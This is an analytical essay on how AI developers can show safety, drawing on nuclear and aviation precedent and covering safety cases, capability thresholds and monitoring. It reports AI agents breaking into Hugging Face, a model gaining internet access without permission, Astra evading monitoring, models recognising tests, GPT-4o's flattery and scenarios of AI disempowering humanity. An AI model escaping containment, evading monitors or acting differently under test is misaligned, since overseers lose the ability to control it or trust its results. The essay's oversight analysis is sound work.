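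In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, explains how the regulator missed this. Inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not know what these signs meant and did not fully report them. The NRC considered the operator a "good performer" during those years, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions, though closer scrutiny might have corrected that view.

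The NRC had asked plants of this type to inspect for cracked tubes by the end of 2001, and Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until its scheduled refuelling in March. They compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts. The precursor programme scored the plant's condition at 6 in 1,000 only after workers had found the hole.

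The colour ratings are also weak evidence, because a rating that almost every plant receives is nearly as likely at a declining plant as at an improving one. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) found that about 97 per cent of more than 4,000 inspection findings from 2001 to 2005 were green. Of more than 30,000 reports on the operators' indicators, 156 fell outside the acceptable range.

GAO also found that weaker plants tended to have trouble with human performance and with finding and fixing their own problems. In July 2006 the NRC changed its oversight to take account of safety culture, meaning whether an organisation gives safety problems the attention they deserve. Some in the industry objected that inspectors would have to make subjective judgements about things that are hard to measure.

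Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* still puts 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and five in the second. Both Watts Bar reactors were among the five (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). The plants may well be safe, but the ratings alone can't rule out another Davis-Besse.

### Confidential reports in aviation

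On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Its staff remove names before they share a report. The FAA generally does not fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

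NASA has received about two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and sends alerts to people who can fix a problem, such as a confusing chart. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often a problem occurs. The number can double because an airline has encouraged its pilots to report.

Collecting reports of near misses also does little good if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found records of 85 earlier cases since October 2021 in which a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The reports and radar data existed, but officials had not used them to change the route.

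An AI version of NASA's reporting scheme would need a recipient that cannot punish or sue the person reporting. Such a scheme might have helped at OpenAI in 2026, where separate teams noticed parts of the agents' behaviour weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Eight indicators for AI releases

An AI developer could score near misses as the NRC does. Suppose a request for help with a pathogen gets past a model's training to refuse, and a classifier then blocks it. If the classifier misses one such request in 100, the near miss would count as one hundredth of a successful attack. But the developer would need to measure that miss rate against people who are trying hard to get through, and the rate would change as they shared methods. The NRC already had a model of how reactors fail when it began its programme, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The NRC left out the upper thresholds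 for some indicators because it could not link them to risk data. Developers can track the following eight indicators without a model of failure, though each is less informative than a probability.

A developer that is learning writes down before each stage what it expects to see and which result would make it stop. Its predictions should improve, and it should sometimes stop. A developer that is drifting keeps its expectations vague or changes a limit once it reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of twelve published company policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Most did not rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, which leaves room to reinterpret a result. A developer can also appear to be learning by setting a limit that no foreseeable model will reach, so an outsider should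 hold a dated copy of the predictions and score them.

If a developer is learning, its staff should find a growing share of serious faults before users or victims do, whereas under drift outsiders keep finding them first. A company could raise its share by logging trivial faults or by making outside research harder, so the count should include only serious faults, and outside researchers need to keep their access.

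A company that is learning should take less and less time to correct faults and to disclose them. A drifting company may still correct faults quickly, because a broken product loses customers, but take longer and longer to tell the people affected. The easiest way to make these times look shorter is to measure them from when managers accept that there is a problem. Measuring from the first internal warning would prevent this, and would have added weeks to the times in the Hugging Face case.

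After a real repair, failures with the same cause become rarer throughout the company. If the company is drifting, they recur, often in parts of the company where staff never heard about the repair. Because a company can label each recurrence a new kind of failure, it should define the categories of cause in advance.

The direction and timing of rule changes can help tell learning from drift. A company that is learning may loosen rules as well as tighten them, but the loosening should follow direct tests of the hazard, as it did with recombinant DNA. A company that is drifting loosens rules when a launch is close or a rival is ahead, and tightens them mainly after public embarrassment. It can hide the loosening by keeping the written rule and doing less to meet it, for instance by shortening tests when the rule sets no minimum time.

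**Severity per unit of use.** Incident counts rise with use, and the two worst nuclear precursors of the decade outweighed the other 72. The developer should therefore weight incidents by severity and divide by the amount of similar use. This rate should fall if the developer is learning, and should rise or go unmeasured if it is drifting. Counting dissimilar use would make the rate misleadingly low. Six serious incidents in a million agent tasks is a rate of six per million, but adding 99 million harmless chats to the total cuts it to 0.06 per million.

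A developer that is learning sometimes halts work over a fault the public doesn't know about, giving up revenue or its lead to do so, whereas one that is drifting halts after the fault becomes public or when the product was late anyway. The halt should come with a dated record of the fault and what has to change before work resumes, to stop the company from relabelling an ordinary delay as a safety pause.

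If a company is learning, outside reviewers with enough access should be able to confirm that its repairs work, and over time they should find fewer serious problems that the company had missed. If it is drifting, it narrows their access as the results get worse. It can also choose friendly reviewers or control which dates they examine. Even reviewers with access can miss a problem, as at Davis-Besse, where independent inspectors on site saw the deposits without understanding them.

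### Applying them to 2025 and 2026

"Unknown" in this table means that public evidence is missing or points both ways.

| Indicator | Record | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and stopping rules | OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards, but it halted only part of the work on Astra | Drift |
| Who finds surprises | Users complained about GPT-4o and Hugging Face found its own intrusion; OpenAI's staff caught the faults of September 2026 | Learning |
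| Time to correction and disclosure | OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o within days, but continued its security tests for weeks after the first warnings; it disclosed its link to Hugging Face in a day, but took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach | Unknown |
| Recurrence | A model again gained internet access without permission in September 2026, after OpenAI had announced new controls | Drift |
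| Rule changes | OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 loosened rules partly because of rivals; OpenAI tightened its rules after the July break-in | Drift |
| Severity per unit of use | No regular public rate; Anthropic's single search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs | Unknown |
| Halts at real cost | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that its own testers found | Learning |
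| Outside verification | METR and Redwood studied OpenAI's agents and reported weaknesses, but had not verified the repairs | Unknown |

Three pieces of evidence favor drift and two favor learning, but the count doesn't settle the question because some evidence is stronger. The September escape is the clearest evidence of drift, since a known failure returned after an announced repair. But containing capable agents is hard, so a careful developer might have had the same failure. The escape was also smaller than July's. Its likelihood ratio for drift is probably nearer 1.3 than 4.

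The cancelled release is the best evidence of learning, because OpenAI gave up a product over what its own tests found. It is weaker than the six-to-one example, though. Governments and the press were watching OpenAI closely that September, so a drifting company might have cancelled too.

The marks for stopping rules and rule changes also overlap, because both rest partly on OpenAI's habit of revising its rules around the time they begin to bind. A defender would say that OpenAI did specify the safeguards for Astra, but in a different document. If so, the mark for stopping rules would be unknown. The record shows that OpenAI responds forcefully to failures, but it gives much less reason to think that these responses prevent the next failure. The strictest controls were only a few months old by the end of the period, and half a year without another escape would be only weak evidence for learning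 over drift.

### When better detection raises the count

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records and found incidents that nobody had noticed. Much of that summer's rise in disclosures came from these searches, so the rise alone doesn't show that AI agents became much more dangerous.

Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents in one year and its monitors catch 10 per cent of them. The next year the agents cause 60, and better monitors catch half. The published count rises from 10 to 30, although the true number has fallen by 40 per cent. If the developer were judged only on its published count, it would have been better off keeping the old monitors.

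The nuclear programme has had the same problem. Sattison describes repeated changes to the reporting rules, screening criteria and risk models. In 1987 analysts found 63 precursors, but a new cut-off left only 33 in the main results. He concluded that nobody should infer overall risk trends from the yearly reports, and argued that a good programme must distinguish real progress from improvements in finding events.

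Developers can run this year's monitor over last year's logs to judge both years by the same standard. They can also plant harmless fake violations. If the monitor catches 10 of 20, it probably catches about half of the real ones that resemble them.

Comparing two separate monitors gives another estimate of the total number of incidents, including those neither caught. If one finds 40 incidents, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the second monitor caught 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 per cent. Its 30 incidents are then about 30 per cent of the total, so there were roughly 100 in all. The estimate is too low if both monitors tend to miss the same incidents.

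### Who holds the missing evidence

| Missing evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Agent tasks and hours, with every violation and its severity | The developers |
| Predictions, staff objections and time spent testing before each launch | The developers' safety teams, executives and boards |
| Misconfigured tests at shared suppliers | The suppliers, such as Irregular, and their customers |
| Harm to organisations that the agents entered | Those organisations, and the governments investigating for them |
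| Number of incidents in Europe | OpenAI and Anthropic, whom the European Commission has asked for it |

Developers hold most of the evidence. The record covers mainly the two that have published detailed accounts of their failures, although METR counted twelve companies with safety policies at the end of 2025. Companies that publish less appear to have fewer failures in a table like the one above, but they would probably publish little whether they were learning, drifting or not looking for failures.

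## Can developers prove a frontier AI model safe before release?

A safety case would require AI developers to organize their evidence into an argument that others can challenge. British nuclear operators have written safety cases since the 1960s, but researchers only began around 2024 to work out what one for a frontier AI model would contain.

### How the argument fits together

A safety case starts with a top claim, for instance that a model poses no unacceptable risk when the public uses it through a website. It breaks this into sub-claims that would together make the top claim true, and breaks those down further until evidence can support each one directly. The context, which Buhl and colleagues call the scope, covers the model's version, tools, users and safeguards.

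The top claim of a safety case must be about outcomes, as Buhl and colleagues stress. A company could run the best available tests and still release a dangerous model, so the tests count only as evidence, and the developer must also explain why the tests are good enough. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator decides.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI model into four kinds:

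1. The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
2. The model might be able to, but the controls around it would prevent one.
3. The model could get past the controls, but it can be trusted not to cause harm.
4. A more capable AI adviser, which people have good reason to trust, judges the model safe.

Developers today mostly rely on the first kind, which stops working once a model is capable enough. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities. They also found little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in any industry, though most practitioners think they help.

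### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at chemistry, and a reviewer is worried about sarin, a nerve agent. The developer claims that for the next twelve months the model will give nobody serious help in making it, meaning that it won't raise a novice's chance of success by more than five percentage points over what search engines and older models already allow. The claim applies only while the developer hosts the model, keeps its safeguards on and doesn't let customers train it further.

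| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The model can't give serious help, even when it tries | A trial compares novices with and without the model on harmless stand-in tasks | The testers fail to bring out everything the model can do |
| B. If it could, the safeguards would block the help | Experts make 3,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, and all of them fail | Attackers find methods that the experts didn't think of |
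| C. The conditions stay as described | Security audits, and a rule that any new version or tool needs a new case | Someone steals the weights, or the developer adds a tool without checking |

The top claim follows if C is true and at least one of A and B is true, so A and B back each other up.

A small trial is weak evidence that a model gives novices little help with a dangerous task. Suppose each group has 20 novices, and three succeed with the model against two without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's effect on the success rate runs from roughly 15 percentage points lower to 25 points higher. The developer would need about 300 people in each group to narrow the margin to five points either way. The trial also relies on a stand-in task, and nobody can run the real task to check that the two are similar enough.

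For B, the rule of three puts the chance of getting past the safeguards below 1 in 1,000 per attempt. Someone who made 500 similar attempts could therefore have up to a 39 per cent chance of success. To lower that upper limit to 1 per cent, the experts would need to make about 150,000 attempts without success.

The argument is weakest where A and B both depend on the testers' skill. If the testers don't know how to get the best out of the model, they will underestimate its chemistry ability and also fail to find the way past its safeguards. Suppose the reviewer thinks A and B each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the two doubts were independent, the chance that both are wrong would be 1 per cent. If half of each doubt is about the testers' skill, the chance is about 5 per cent. A shared cause weakened the nuclear plant's two identical pumps in the same way.

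Suppose the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people would be 1 in 10,000 if both sub-claims were wrong. Multiplying that by the 5 per cent chance that both are wrong gives five in a million, 50 times Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit. At such low limits, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

Unlike a pump, a capable model can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes the results misleading. OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set levels at which test recognition blocks progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

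### What the research says is missing

*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, was an early proposal to apply to high-risk AI the norm that developers must prove safety first. Regulators would set limits on certain risks, and developers would have to show that their work stayed below those limits. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. Buhl and colleagues then described what a safety case would contain and how companies and regulators might use one. Neither paper tested its proposal on a real model.

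Researchers have since sketched safety cases for particular dangers. In 2025 a group led by Tomek Korbak at the British government's AI Security Institute outlined an argument that an AI agent working inside a company would not leak sensitive data. The argument depends on testers building a version of the model that tries to leak data and checking whether the company's controls stop it. The developer must show that the testers' version was good enough at leaking data, and that the controls work as well in real use as in the test.

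Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare this work with safety practice in established industries and find large gaps. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing out that nuclear power and aviation use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justifies AI safety cases only if the researchers also adopt the methods those industries use. They have several specific complaints:

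- **Timing.** AI cases mostly start when the model is finished. In other industries the case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired.
- **Missing reasoning.** One published template claims that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and supports this directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two.
- **Organisation.** Some AI researchers imply that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weaker systems. Feakins and colleagues think it matters more as systems become more capable.
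- **Splitting.** Some researchers propose separate cases for different phases such as early training, although decisions in one phase affect the others.

The most serious complaint is about timing. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that successful test flights are only part of the evidence. In the sarin example, sub-claims A and B both rest on tests of a finished model. If the developer had also filtered relevant chemistry out of the training data, it could add a sub-claim that did not depend entirely on the testers' skill.

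Feakins and colleagues criticise a young literature, and they acknowledge that some of it already mentions earlier stages. Their own example covers models that hide their aims and models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It builds on earlier theoretical sketches, so it can show how to organise the argument but not whether a real model would pass.

Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, has objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The concern is reasonable, since someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe has less reason to look for evidence that it isn't. The official review of the Nimrod crash criticised safety cases written with that aim. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development,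 and that Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers call "paper safety". Their answer depends on companies writing cases properly, which the Nimrod's contractor and operator failed to do.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a more political criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones, which they call "safety revisionism". Older hazardous industries judge systems against risk limits that society came to accept over decades. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the AI industry has instead used the supposed arms race to justify promoting its own, weaker limits, and that this is especially dangerous in military systems.

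Buhl and colleagues' limit of one chance in ten million per year is a partial counterexample because it is demanding by any industry's standards, but it is only an illustration. OpenAI's 2025 framework asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks and lets the company decide what is sufficient, so a reviewer has little to measure a safety case against. The clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model fits Khlaaf and Myers West's description better than anything in the research papers.

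### What developers now require of themselves

Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an "affirmative case" once its models reached a high level of capability. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), the company would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind's framework also refers to safety cases.

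OpenAI added several requirements in the second half of 2026:

| 2026 | Step that had to wait | What OpenAI asked for | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and tests giving more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| By 9 September | Wider internal use of Astra | A passing result on alignment tests | OpenAI |
| 28 September | Continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run | Structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case | Several senior managers, each with a veto |
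| 18 November | Moving from research to internal use, and from there to outside use | A safety review | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee |

The August condition comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the condition on Astra comes from Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also wants the law to require developers to monitor models for misaligned behaviour and show that effective safeguards are in place. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders then proposed on 30 November that companies prove their safeguards adequate before each new capability limit.

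OpenAI's September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, stated that documentation "should be required" before such runs continue. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" because each level of capability brings new and unexpected complexity, which makes such cases hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. This is a fair reason for modesty, but it creates a problem for OpenAI's argument for gradual release, which depends on each system resembling the last.

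OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover alignment, containment, monitoring and responsibility during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the research lead or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to stop a run. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. Staff would also write down how the run could go wrong, which partly answers Greenblatt.

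Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the full list would be a large improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that a list of known risks would miss others, as the accident lists did before Three Mile Island. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes, so that the decision doesn't rest with a single layer of management. Extra vetoes would add little if everyone relied on the same analysis, as the *Challenger* reviewers did.

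The September guidelines leave out internal and public deployment. The November policy covers both, and in it OpenAI explains that different protections matter at different stages. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, more depends on the model behaving well. A developer therefore can't reuse its safety case for training at release, because the most important claim is now about the model's behavior. That claim is also harder to support, since a developer can inspect a sandbox more easily than a model's dispositions.

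### Has anyone outside seen a completed case?

Anthropic came close in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on whether its own models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though it disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic called it a risk report, and it covered only one kind of danger. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so nobody had to accept the report's argument before release.

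On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Transluce, was to receive safety-case documents along with models and test results. Another, Apollo Research, was to send six people for four months to examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for working covertly against the company.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
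- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect this.

These are the sub-claims of a safety case, and outsiders check the evidence for each. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

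Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would have the same access as employees, and critics say these agreements fall well short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves in advance which documents and staff Transluce can reach. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that conversations with employees reveal blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

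Under these terms, the assessors can test individual sub-claims. Finding a sub-claim that the developer left out is harder and requires the access the critics want. Before the Hugging Face break-in, different OpenAI teams had each seen part of the problem, and an outsider allowed to speak only to approved staff might not have met any of those teams.

### Can anyone inspect a general-purpose model well enough?

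In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, doubts that safety engineers' methods carry over to advanced AI. He explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They then specify the conditions it will work in, and they usually consider harm from intended use, not deliberate attacks. He argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI raises unsolved scientific problems.

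Each step is easier for a reactor. A plant has a fence, while an AI agent can write new programs and act on other people's computers, so the system's boundary is unclear. Designers can list a reactor's operating conditions, but the public will use a general-purpose model for purposes nobody has listed. The sarin case concerns deliberate attack from the start. Engineers also know what each of a reactor's valves is for, whereas developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it.

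The objection is strong against a broad claim that a model is safe for everyone and every use. Critics of the AI companies answer that the difficulty is no excuse, and the norm of proving safety first leads to the same answer. Sean Heelan's view is that a developer who can't guarantee safe training must solve that problem itself, and this applies equally to release. David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned, argues that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation, though losing control of an AI system could do more harm than a meltdown (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*).

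Requiring a complete safety case before releasing any AI product would stop a great deal of harmless and useful work, because nobody could write one even for an ordinary chatbot. Established industries don't demand completeness. British nuclear operators, for example, may leave some questions open until a later stage.

A developer can also narrow its safety claim until the evidence supports it. If the sarin case fails for general access, the developer could offer the model only to chemists whose identities it has checked, or block chemistry questions for everyone else and test that block. It would then have to show only that the restriction holds. If it can't show that either, the objection about general-purpose models no longer explains the failure, and the model should stay inside the company.

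## At what capability level should proof come before release?

An ordinary chatbot doesn't need a complete safety case before release, but a model that could help somebody start a pandemic does. Somewhere between the two, learning from use stops being good enough. Several developers have set such thresholds in their own rules, and in November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed new thresholds for the whole industry.

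### When learning from failure stops working

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that AI disaster is most likely where people can't fix problems by building something, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. People solve most engineering problems this way, and if the method works for AI too, they will probably fix its problems in time. Wentworth therefore thinks safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. One is a sudden jump in ability, after which the new system has to be right the first time. Another is a system that behaves well only to win people's trust, so that watching it reveals nothing wrong.

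Wentworth adds that training on human approval can hide faults, because it rewards a model for looking right to its raters. GPT-4o's flattery, encouraged by users' approval, was a mild example.

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines the first moment at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. People would have only one chance then, because nobody could learn from that failure. One system might have this power alone, several might have it if they worked together, or many might have it if they all happened to misbehave at about the same time. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly avoid ever giving a single system that much power. The other cases are harder to avoid once very capable agents work throughout the economy. People can still learn from earlier attempts with less at stake, but only if the lessons apply when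 the stakes rise.

Iteration is unsafe when the possible harm is severe and either the fault stays hidden, the harm is too fast or too permanent to correct, or lessons from weaker systems don't apply to stronger ones.

People who expect continuous progress doubt that these conditions will often hold. OpenAI's case for learning from use is based on that continuity. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* argues more broadly that AI will transform the economy over decades, because inventing a method, building products on it and getting people to adopt them all take time. On this view, people will stay in control without drastic measures, and society should become more resilient. The argument is good for jobs, where the effects depend on employers changing how they work, but weaker for attacks, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them.

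Progress can also be continuous and still too fast, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to all of them in about three years. If a developer needs six months to find a fault, repair it and check the repair, AI would become able to do about another 13 per cent of jobs in that time, at the forecast's average pace. Gradual release depends on little changing during each such cycle, and continuous progress doesn't guarantee that.

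### The thresholds now in force

OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if the harm it could cause would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", which is close to Wentworth's and Carlsmith's concern. The company sets two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
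|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
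| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation's gains in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches its High capability level for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires the safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security at the High level.

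Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, covers models that could help with known chemical and biological weapons or with new and far more destructive ones, models with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and models that could automate research, including AI research. Anthropic assesses these dangers in published risk reports, which also cover internal use. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that reaches any of these levels, and also before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the levels for AI research. At all three companies, their own leaders decide whether the evidence is good enough.

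OpenAI also has a second set of rules for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a much lower bar than in the first set. OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

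### Astra's Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September 2026, less than four weeks after first saying that it couldn't rule the level out. Two days later it began releasing the model, but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Acting on doubt was right, and it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. But OpenAI's own rules required the safeguards during development, and most of that development had presumably taken place under lighter controls.

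Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring to control its most capable models, so proof of safety became harder to obtain with the same increase in ability that made it necessary.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

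They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on its own computer code. The third column of this table assumes natural logarithms:

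| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 per cent | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 per cent | Reason usefully in steps |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47 per cent | Solve open problems in mathematics |
| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 per cent | Unknown |

Perplexity improves smoothly, but Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Perplexity can therefore indicate that the next model will be different, but not how it will differ. The steps in a reactor's rise to full power are more informative because engineers can calculate how much heat and radioactivity each one produces.

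Pachocki also admits that training a model to reason at length makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity, and that companies measure perplexity on different data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that the different data make companies hard to compare, and researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

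Altman and Brockman want developers to show, at the first threshold, that people can still monitor what the models do. This is a sensible place to start, given what happened with Astra. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, 2026). OpenAI was once more specific about enforcement. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it expected that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for AI, with the power to inspect systems, demand audits and restrict deployment.

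### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposal the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block any release, internal training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.

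Amodei's most specific idea concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of later models. An agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a reactor.

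A waiting period works more like a reactor's delayed neutrons than its control rods, because it can't stop the process as control rods can stop a reaction. Delayed neutrons give operators time to respond, and a waiting period similarly gives time by delaying each model's contribution to the next.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation of its model using the previous one. A 75-day wait lengthens the cycle to 195 days, or 1.6 times as long. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle 3.5 times as long. The wait therefore slows development proportionally more when development is faster. These figures are upper limits, because the company can keep working with its older model during the wait.

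Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In this example, the wait lengthens the cycle by 12 per cent at the slower pace and 47 per cent at the faster one. Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

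Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours slowing it, estimated what these measures would achieve. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the median delays are:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
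| Wait of 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These figures come from his group's model and are highly uncertain. They suggest the wait is more useful for examining a model than for slowing the development of dangerous abilities.

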